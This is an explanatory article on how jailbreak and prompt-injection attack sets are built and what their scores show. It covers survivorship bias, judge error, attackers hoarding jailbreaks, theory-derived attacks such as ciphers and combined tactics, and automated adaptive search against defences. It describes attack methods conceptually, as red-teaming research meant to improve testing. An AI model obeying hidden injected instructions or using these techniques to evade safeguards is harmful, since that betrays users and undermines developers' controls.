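# Testing future AI systems with attacks that worked in the past

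## What attack sets are and what a passing score is meant to show

An attack set is a stored collection of inputs meant to make an AI system break its rules. Developers and outside evaluators use these sets mostly to test large language models, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer questions and write code by continuing a text, and that can send emails or operate a computer when connected to the right tools. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to ignore orders from strangers, and an attack set tests how well that training holds. Many of the inputs worked against an earlier model, and testers run them again on each new one. A model passes if few or none of the inputs work. It is less clear what a pass shows, because people use the same score to support quite different conclusions.

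### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, a user whose direct question about a dangerous chemical is refused might ask it again as part of a novel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the term similarly in its glossary of attacks on machine learning.

In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, to make it act against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The trick can work because a language model has no separate channels for instructions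 and data. It receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this vulnerability completely. Some organisations also use the term for a user who types commands to override the developer's. They call this "direct" injection and the hidden kind "indirect".

### From attacks to a score

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu et al., 2026), describes the test procedure formally. The tester starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into a disguised prompt T(P), and collects the model's response R. A judge, usually a program but sometimes a person, then compares R with P and returns "true" if R fulfills the request. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

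"Attempts" can mean several things, so an ASR is close to meaningless without its denominator. Suppose testers try each of 100 scenarios ten times, where each scenario pairs a task with something an attacker wants. If 30 of the 1,000 tries succeed, the ASR per attempt is 3%. The ASR per scenario, which counts a scenario as lost if any of its ten tries succeeds, could be 5% (if all 30 successes fell in five scenarios) or 30% (if they fell in thirty different ones).

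Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the number of tries can affect an attack's success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance over 392 tries. They chose 392 because a published comparison had used that many responses per request for one jailbreak method and only one for its rival, then rated the first more effective. In their own test of Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, they repeated each undisguised request 50 times at a setting that makes responses more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study, with about as many tries, scored 88%.

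The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real scenarios vary a good deal. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25. Attacks must therefore succeed much less often in some scenarios than the average suggests.

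The judge also introduces errors. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is α times the share of real successes that the judge correctly identifies, plus (1 − α) times the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge's mix of missed successes and wrongly counted failures differs between them.

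### Where the attacks come from

The provenance of an attack set is the source of its attacks, and there are three main ones.

An in-the-wild set is a collection of attacks that people outside the laboratory have used successfully. For example, a user finds that a certain role-play makes a chatbot stop refusing requests and posts it on a forum, and a researcher adds it to the set. Because the set contains only attacks that worked and became known, using it can lead to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed a filter while ignoring the rest.

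Other attacks come from theory. NIST describes a weakness called mismatched generalisation, in which a model's general training covers more kinds of input than its safety training, so the model understands some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. From this, a tester can predict that harmful requests in a rarely used language will get through more often, and can write test items before anyone has seen one succeed.

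Automated search is the remaining source of attacks. One model proposes an attack, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the first model uses the score to revise its next proposal. No human has to take part once the loop is running.

An attack is static if its author fixed it before seeing the system under test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) says that a static benchmark "fixes the attack strings before the defense is deployed". An adaptive attack is one that somebody develops against the particular system, using its responses. The same text can be adaptive at first and static later. An attack that a search program worked out against last year's model was adaptive then, and becomes static once a tester stores it and replays it on this year's model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues,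 2025) objects to testers reusing a fixed set of prompts that worked on some previous model at the time of publication, a practice it found to be common in research on defences.

### Three claims

Whether the habit is a mistake depends on what the tester wants to claim. A passing score may have to support any of these:

(a) The known holes are still closed (the regression claim, after the software engineer's term for checking that old bugs have not come back).

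(b) Failures in ordinary use will be about this frequent (the frequency claim).

(c) A determined attacker will not get in (the worst-case claim).

The function h(x) is 1 if input x makes the system fail and 0 if it does not. The regression claim is that h(x) = 0 for every x on a list. The tester can check the whole list, and the result shows whether the claim is true, apart from judge errors and the chance involved in trying each input only once. The frequency claim is about the average of h over the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. The worst-case claim is that h(x) = 0 for every x an attacker could find with the time and money available.

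One of these claims can be true when another is false. A model that had memorised the 2,000 items of a set and refused only those would satisfy the regression claim, but its score would be no evidence for the frequency or worst-case claims. A model that fails once in 100,000 ordinary conversations may be good enough for the frequency claim, but the worst-case claim is false if an attacker can reproduce that failure at will.

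An attack set is also an unrepresentative sample for estimating how often a model will fail in use, since most of what people send to a model is not an attack. Average success rates for indirect injections against OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models ran from 2.94% to 3.77%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use. The GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's description of its tests of the models, lists jailbreaks and prompt injections under "Robustness Evaluations" and has a separate heading for a simulation of deployment, which forecasts changes in disallowed content.

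### Zero successes in 2,000 attempts

Suppose a tester runs 2,000 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^2,000, which is about 5% when p = 0.15%. A higher rate would make the result even less likely, so the tester can report 0.15%, or one in 667, as a 95% upper bound on the success rate. By the rule of three, the bound after n attempts without a success is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

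Medicine has long used the rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had the side effect being studied, and also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for that effect. A tester likewise has to check how thoroughly the judge looked for successful attacks.

Even with zero successful attacks, the bound allows a failure rate of 0.15%, which would produce 1,500 failures in a million attempts. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts would have an 82% chance of getting through the 2,000-attempt test without a failure.

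The bound also depends on conditions that attack sets often fail to meet, one of which is that the attempts are independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that test writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and that a model which resists one prompt from a template will probably resist the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation among them. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 2,000 attempts then count as about 590 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.5%.

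The other condition, that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test, matters more. Kaur shows that without this assumption, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use, since all the failures may come from kinds of input that the test barely covered and users send constantly. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries were ordinary chat, though, so the sets might still resemble what real attackers send. Nobody has published a large enough collection of real attack traffic to check.

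If the distribution of queries stays the same, testers can predict behavior on more queries than they sampled. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces a bad output. The largest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the method could forecast rare failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses related statistics to predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test. "Worst case" there means the worst among queries of the same sort, but an attacker can deliberately write queries of a different sort.

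The 0.15% therefore does not support the worst-case claim, even loosely. Attackers change something after a refusal and try again, rather than drawing inputs at random, and they need to succeed only once. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) confirmed successes in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 static attempts against each model it tested. When attacks that could respond to refusals succeeded, they usually did so within one or two revisions.

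Adaptive testing comes closer to addressing the worst-case claim, but it produces few trials. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%, and that holds only for attackers of similar skill and budget. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the same procedure reliably breaks weak models and seldom breaks sound ones. In one of Kaur's examples, the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against weak models and 10% against sound ones, and one failed campaign is as strong evidence as 4,400 clean results from fixed prompts on a rare harm. Testers would have to measure those rates on reference models, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports them.

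### What "more capable" changes

All of this applies to testing a single system. Replaying an old attack set on a more capable system introduces a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the systems or inputs used to build the test and those the tester wants to judge.

New tools are the clearest case, because a set written for a chatbot without tools could not include attacks that depend on them. In early 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) extended a public set of injection tests for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that staff gave an agent running on an October 2024 model a command line and added attacks missing from the original set, such as running a program from an untrusted address and copying out a user's files in bulk. These attacks often worked. New tools also increase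 the possible damage, which David C measures as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. A good result in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The attack that VentureBeat describes failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment but succeeded on the graphical interface.

Longer inputs give an attacker more room to hide an instruction in a large document or steer a conversation over many turns, and an attack set made up of single short messages doesn't test either method.

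A weaker model may pass an item only because it lacks a skill the attack requires, and a more capable model may then fail it. For example, a model that cannot read a cipher is safe from requests written in it. Once a model can read the cipher, its safety depends on whether its safety training generalises to those requests. NIST calls the failure to generalise in this way mismatched generalisation.

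Safety training also changes from one model to the next, often for the better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it trained with new robustness techniques, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of steps. But developers train on attacks too. TechRepublic reports that for GPT-5.6, OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red and used the attacks it found to strengthen the defences. If a new model has trained on the attacks in an old set, or on close variants of them, a pass is good evidence for the regression claim but weak evidence for any broader claim.

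A test result may need to specify the model's configuration as well as its name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, and an attack that fails against Fable may work against Mythos.

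## Collecting attacks that worked, and what the record leaves out

Builders of in-the-wild sets collect attacks from public forums, chat logs, a developer's own traffic and competitions. Whatever the source, the set contains a small fraction of what people tried. The missing attacks also differ from the collected ones in ways that matter when testing a stronger model.

### Forums, chat logs and competitions

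JailbreakChat was a website where users posted jailbreaks for ChatGPT and voted on how well they worked. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, copied 79 prompts from it into their collection, JailbreakHub, along with prompts from Reddit, the chat platform Discord, two other websites and two public datasets. JailbreakHub contains 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks.

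Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users' own labels to identify jailbreaks. A Reddit post counted if the user had tagged it "Jailbreak", and everything on one subreddit devoted to jailbreaking counted automatically. Three people checked a sample and agreed almost perfectly on which prompts were jailbreaks. But a prompt did not have to work to be included, so a set scraped this way is a record of attacks that somebody thought worth posting. When the researchers tried 55 of the prompts on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the average prompt got an answer to a forbidden question 69% of the time. Fifteen worked more than 95% of the time and another 22 more than 80%, so the remaining 18 averaged less than a third.

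Chat logs contain attacks that nobody posted. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) searched two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots for single-turn conversations (one message, one reply) in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either side as harmful. The researchers then sent each message to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that made it respond harmfully. GPT-4 named the tactics in each of these, starting from a list of 35 that the researchers had found by hand. This produced about 105,000 entries, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics.

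A developer can build a similar collection from its own traffic by keeping the prompts that earlier models handled badly, as OpenAI does for its Challenging Prompts set.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that offered $171,800 in prizes for attacking AI models and ran for a month in the spring of 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of the attempts (3.4%) succeeded. To turn the successful attempts into an attack set, the organisers applied a stricter judge and then sampled at most five attacks for each pairing of a model with a scenario. That left 4,700 attacks, about one for every 380 attempts.

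### Five filters

An attack gets into a set only if somebody tries it, it succeeds on the model being attacked, somebody notices, that person discloses it, and the builder of the set keeps it after removing duplicates. Its chance of inclusion is the product of its chances at each step, given that it passed the earlier ones. Suppose two technique families are equally useful to attackers, but attacks from one are ten times less likely to pass all five steps. The set will then contain a tenth as many of them. A tester who knew this factor could correct for it by giving the rarer family more weight, but that wouldn't work for a family with zero chance of passing some step, because the set would contain no attacks from it.

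A record of past attacks contains only attacks that someone tried, and people attack the models they use, for purposes those models can serve. FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts, asks uploaders which model a prompt is for. In the JailbreakHub dataset, 90% of the jailbreaks from that site were for GPT-3.5 and under 3% were for the stronger GPT-4. Researchers who write or choose attacks narrow the range further. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Nineteen of them worked only on single-turn attacks, and ten used existing collections unchanged, so they kept the gaps in those collections.

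A collection of successful attacks leaves out any attack that failed on the collector's model, even if it would work on another. WildTeaming selects attacks by whether they work on Tulu2-7B, so it excludes those that require a skill such a small model lacks, such as reading a cipher. This makes the set less useful for testing stronger systems, because the excluded attacks might work on a more capable model.

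Research on web search suggests how much one system's failures can distort a collection. MS MARCO is a large set of search queries used to test search systems. Its annotators usually saw ten passages that a single system had retrieved for each query, and if none held an answer, the query was dropped. That happened to 38% of the queries in one part of the set and 45% in another. In *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) tried four other ranking methods on 50 well-formed queries that had been dropped. Each method found an answer in its top ten results for 56% to 68% of them. The losses also varied by type of question, with 28% of questions about locations dropped, against 47% of those asking for a description or a number.

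Gupta and MacAvaney then simulated a harsher filter by keeping only queries that the original system had answered with its first passage. Scores went down, although one might expect a harsher filter to leave easier queries. The best of the four methods scored 0.332 on this smaller set and 0.365 on the full one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers therefore can't correct for survivorship bias by assuming that it always raises scores. The four methods stayed in the same order, but their scores were far enough apart that this is only weak evidence that the bias preserves rankings.

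A collection drawn from chat logs leaves out any harmful exchange that the moderation tool doesn't flag. The opposite mistake, counting a failed attack as a success, adds attacks that never worked. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but also wrongly counts 1% of the failures. It passes 90 real attacks and 99 false ones, so false attacks make up more than half the set. They will probably fail on the next model too, and testers will wrongly credit that model with resisting them. A stricter judge, such as the one in the 2025 competition, excludes many false attacks but also some genuine borderline ones.

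Some of the Discord users in JailbreakHub's sources asked others not to spread their prompts to public platforms, to avoid detection. One group of similar prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The secrecy made sense because developers can patch the prompts they see. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Yet changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Developers have had the best chance to patch public prompts, but a model that resists their exact wording may still be vulnerable to close variants.

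A few people write a large share of the attacks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, 632 posted one each. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. If none of those jailbreaks overlap, 3.5% of the accounts supplied about 18% of the total. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later prompt-injection competition in which one participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest cluster of near-copies. A model that happens to resist that person's template gets 63 passes.

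How much removing duplicates helps depends on what counts as a duplicate. If only identical texts count, all 63 stay in. If texts with the same meaning count, only one remains, and removing the rest also removes the information about how popular the template was and which small changes made it work. The 2025 set also had a cap of five attacks for each pairing of its 44 scenarios and 22 models. That allowed at most 4,840 attacks, and the set holds 4,700. Nearly every pairing filled its quota, so a model that people broke constantly contributes about as many attacks as one they broke rarely.

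### Scores that fall while the model stays the same

Language models respond with some randomness, so an attack may work on one try and fail on the next. Suppose a collector tries each attack once and keeps those that succeed. An attack that works with probability p stays in the set with probability p. If the collector reruns the kept attacks on the same model, their expected success rate is

E[p²] / E[p],

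where both averages run over all the attacks that the collector tried, including the discarded ones.

For example, suppose a collector tries 1,000 attacks, of which 900 work 2% of the time and 100 work 60% of the time. On the first run, 18 of the weak attacks and 60 of the strong ones succeed, and the collector keeps these 78. On a second run against the same model, the 18 weak attacks produce on average 0.36 successes and the 60 strong ones 36. The score falls from 100% to about 47%, even though the model hasn't changed.

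The drop is larger if people try each attack several times and save it if it works even once, as forum users and competitors presumably often do. With ten tries each, about 165 of the weak attacks enter the set along with nearly all of the strong ones, and the expected success rate on a rerun is only 24%. This happens in real sets too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks they had kept, each on the model it had originally worked on, many failed.

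The fair baseline for a new model is therefore the old model's rerun rate. In the first example, a new model that scores 30% has improved from 47%. A tester who compares it with the original 100% will report a much bigger gain. If the developer retired the old model before anyone measured its rerun rate, the tester can't separate improvement from chance.

A collector could instead require two successes in a row. In the example, this removes nearly all the weak attacks and raises the rerun rate to 59%, but it also removes 24 of the 60 strong attacks that passed once. For some purposes, the weak attacks are also worth keeping. If an attack works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting through. A set made only of reliable attacks gives steadier scores, but it leaves out some that a patient attacker would use.

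### Tests built from one model's mistakes

Requiring attacks to succeed repeatedly deals with chance, but a test made up of items that one model got wrong is still unfair to that model. Researchers who test image classifiers and language models encountered this problem years ago.

For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photos that image classifiers misidentify. They downloaded large numbers of photos and deleted every one that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, identified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 were left. They then limited how often the same kind of mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of those by hand. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photos. Classifiers usually identify 90% of typical photos of the same kinds of object, but a newly trained ResNet-50 identified 2.17% of the set, so hardly any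 of the difficulty was due to chance. The photos were also difficult for classifiers that played no part in the selection, such as DenseNet-121, which scored about 2%.

But the selection distorted comparisons between models. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on the usual test photos, and found a sharp bend at the level of ResNet-50. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, and above that level scores climbed steeply. On several test sets collected without such a filter, accuracy rose smoothly with the strength of the classifier. The bend came from the way ImageNet-A was built, but someone who looked only at that test might conclude that classifiers slightly better than ResNet-50 were a breakthrough.

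Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the same problem in language tests. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the questions that were easy for it from four question sets. Filtering with a stronger model generally lowered all the models' scores, but the score of the model used for filtering fell most. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking on the test it had been used to filter, and none rose.

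Phang and colleagues also looked at ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool a model. In two of its three rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did no better than guessing in those rounds, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse, which is hard to explain except by how people chose the questions. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped build it.

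Suppose models A and B are equally robust: 10% of all attacks beat each model, and 40% of the attacks that beat A also beat B. On a test set made from attacks that beat A, A fails on 100% and B on 40%. On a set made from attacks that beat B, the results are reversed. If A is last year's model and B is this year's, the first set will appear to show great progress. The 2025 competition drew attacks from 22 models, which spreads the disadvantage among them, but a model released afterwards still has an advantage over all 22.

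### Attacks that people save for later

Disclosure is the hardest filter to study, since nobody can count the attacks that people keep to themselves. An unsigned post from July 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, examines when an attacker would benefit from withholding a jailbreak. Using it makes the developer more likely to find and patch it. An attacker who waits can use it on a more capable model, which can do more valuable work.

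In the post's model, the attacker waits Δ months. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works is 2^(−Δ/h). Model capability doubles every τ months, and each doubling is assumed to add one more unit of value, so a working jailbreak is worth 1 + Δ/τ. The attacker's expected gain is the product:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. The post sets τ to 4.3 months, which the evaluation organisation METR estimates is the time it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double. For a jailbreak with a half-life of twelve months, the best delay is about 13 months. The jailbreak then has a 47% chance of still working, but it is worth four times as much if it does, so waiting nearly doubles the expected gain. With a half-life of two months, the attacker should use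 it at once. Waiting increases the expected gain only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

These results depend heavily on untested assumptions, including the half-life, which the post has not measured for jailbreaks. It mentions that secret flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years. With a five-year half-life, the formula gives a best delay of nearly seven years. It seems implausible that any attacker would plan that way. The delay is so long partly because the model counts a gain in seven years as much as one today. If the attacker discounts the future by 5% a month, the best delay for a twelve-month half-life falls from 13 months to five.

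The assumption about how fast value grows matters as much. If the value of misuse doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker with a half-life above 4.3 months would wait forever, and one with a shorter half-life would not wait at all. According to the post, value could grow faster or slower than it assumes.

The model also assumes that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. An attacker who can use it without making discovery more likely would do better to use it both now and later. The Discord users who asked others not to spread their prompts may have been doing this. Their attacks stay out of public collections whether they use them or save them, but a developer has a chance of finding a jailbreak in its own logs only if somebody is using it.

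Finally, the post assumes that developers keep strengthening their safeguards, and there is decent evidence that at least some do. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although every model tested could still be jailbroken. Better safeguards probably shorten the life of a jailbreak, which favours using it soon, but they also make it harder to replace, which favours saving it. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering effort and finds little correlation between a model's capability and its resistance, so the half-life of a jailbreak may well differ a lot between developers.

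The model doesn't establish that attackers are hoarding jailbreaks, and the post only calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do. But an attacker has a reason to save a jailbreak only if it seems likely to work on later models, so the hoarded attacks would be the ones a tester would want when judging a more capable system. Prizes may not persuade attackers to disclose them. The 2025 competition paid less than $3 per successful attack on average, which is little for someone whose jailbreak could earn much more elsewhere.

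### Why collect them at all

Attacks that people have used still have advantages. Survivorship bias hardly matters for the regression claim, which is that the known holes are still closed, because attacks that never reached the list can't make that claim false.

The attacks also take little skill and few resources. Most of the accounts in JailbreakHub posted a single jailbreak, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that amateurs wrote most of the jailbreaks. If an amateur can break a model by pasting in a page of text, a developer can't dismiss the result as something only a laboratory could do. The most effective prompts also worked more than 90% of the time on Google's PaLM2 and on two smaller models that had otherwise shown some resistance, so they didn't depend on quirks of ChatGPT, the usual target.

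Users also think of tactics that testers don't. The WildTeaming researchers found 35 tactics by reading about 200 messages, while the full logs produced thousands of clusters, including tactics the researchers had not seen documented before. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* presents the logs as the richest source of tactics, with 5,688 clusters against 162 from PAIR, an automated search method. Those counts come from nearly 17,000 logged messages but only 400 from PAIR. The averages per message are closer, at 6.3 tactics in the logs and 4.6 for PAIR. A collection of forum jailbreaks averaged 6.6, so people do seem to combine more tactics in one message than PAIR does, both in the logs and on forums.

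People may also be better at finding attacks that work widely. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses tests that counted a jailbreak as universal if it drew detailed answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. Attacks guided by experts produced more universal jailbreaks than automated search did, and they carried over better between areas. Gleave thinks this is because people can recognise a pattern that will generalise, while a search program tends to settle on whatever works locally. But those experts were deliberately testing the models, so the result supports hiring skilled attackers more than it supports scraping forums.

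## Generating attacks from theory and by automated search

Testers can create attacks that nobody has posted by writing them from a theory of why models fail, or by running a program that searches for them. Either method can produce attacks that work only if the target model has skills earlier models lacked. A collection of past successes leaves out such attacks.

### Deriving attacks from a theory

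*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) presents the best-known theory of why safety training fails, which gives two causes. One is mismatched generalisation, described earlier, in which a model can interpret kinds of input that its safety training never covered. The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message that makes these goals conflict. If refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely way to continue the text, the model may answer instead.

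Wei and colleagues wrote roughly twenty attacks based on these principles and tried them on 32 harmful requests taken from developers' safety tests. To check whether an attack worked for the reason they supposed, they changed only the part they thought made it work. One competing-objectives attack got GPT-4 to answer 7 of the 32 requests. When a neutral phrase replaced the key one, GPT-4 answered 2, a difference that could be due to chance. Another attack got 8 answers, and none after the researchers inverted its instructions.

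They also tried four popular jailbreaks from the JailbreakChat site. The best of these worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time. The best theory-based attack worked on 94% with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 requests the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, the JailbreakChat attack worked on 86% with GPT-4 and none with Claude, while the theory-based attack worked on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

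The comparison makes the theory look a little better than it should, because it set about twenty theory-based attacks against four from the forum, and versions of several of the theory-based attacks were already circulating online. The most successful attack combined several simpler ones. Each of those did worse alone than the best forum jailbreak, which was also a combination, so combining techniques may have mattered more than where they came from.

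Claude, though, answered each of the 32 requests under at least one of the 28 attacks in the full test, while none of the four forum jailbreaks worked on more than 9% of the requests. Someone who used only those four would have wrongly concluded that the model was nearly immune. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request presented in that style.

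The most useful result for testing future models is that an attack that mostly failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo worked more often on GPT-4. When the requests came in a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of them. It usually couldn't read them, and the researchers labelled 91% of its replies "unclear". GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered 34%. Wei and colleagues expected the same pattern with a cipher that GPT-4 couldn't read reliably but a successor might.

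A tester can write items like that in advance and keep them until a model can read them. The tester then needs to sort the results into three categories, as in this study, to separate refusing a request from failing to understand it. Testing a harmless request in the same cipher helps to tell the two apart.

The theory is loose, however, because nearly any jailbreak can be attributed to one cause or the other once it has worked. Wei and colleagues explain the popular role-play jailbreaks in this way too. They also had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds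 on mismatched generalisation with the more specific conjecture that techniques a model blocks individually may succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Testers can use this idea to make new test items by combining old ones.

### How automated search works

Nasr and colleagues break the search loop described earlier into four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next batch.

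In the reinforcement-learning form, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model five rounds per session, showed it the target's response and a score after each round, and ran 32 sessions for every test item. In the evolutionary form, the attacking model stays fixed. It reads a few earlier attempts and their scores from a store of candidates and writes variations, the best of which are added to the store. A person can run the same loop by reading the target's response and trying again, as more than 500 people did in a competition that the researchers held with $20,000 in prizes.

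The search can also be gradient-based, using the target's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help. This method is very effective against image classifiers, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable on language models, where words can't be changed so finely.

The success of the search depends heavily on how candidates are scored. If the score records only success or failure, every candidate before the first success gets the same score, and the program can only guess what to try next. Nasr and colleagues therefore had another model rate attempts from 1 to 10. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that such ratings worked poorly for injections, which have to trigger one exact action. They instead gave partial credit based on how closely the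 target model's response resembled that action.

### Old attacks against fresh ones

In January 2025 CAISI published a test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which resisted known injections much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest old attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, including a bank and a travel service, so they exploited weaknesses of the model rather than peculiarities of the practice tasks.

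In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences, and even the most effective filter let through 71% of them.

The same researchers ran evolutionary search against four models with no added defence, on 80 injection scenarios. They compared it with one stored attack template from the benchmark:

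| Model | Stored template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training against injections. The stored template ranked the four models in roughly the right order, so it gave some information about their relative strength, although four models is a small sample. Its success rates, however, were far off. It also couldn't show which defences worked better on GPT-5 Mini, because it also scored 0% with each of seven add-on defences, while search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time depending on the defence.

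Old attacks can make a new model look more robust than it is, as Google's tests of Gemini show. Shi and colleagues used 1,799 test prompts containing attacks that automated search had produced against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on attacks of this kind. New searches against Gemini 2.5 then found an attack that worked on 94.6% of held-out conversations in a calendar scenario. The 18% is an average over a large set and the 94.6% is for the best attack in a single scenario, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. But Shi and colleagues write that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

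The training helped. Across three search methods and two scenarios, the best attack's success rate averaged 47 percentage points lower on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0. For the most successful method, the rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in an email scenario but only from 100% to 94.6% in a calendar scenario. Google had included the email tool in the training data but not the calendar tool, which may explain the difference.

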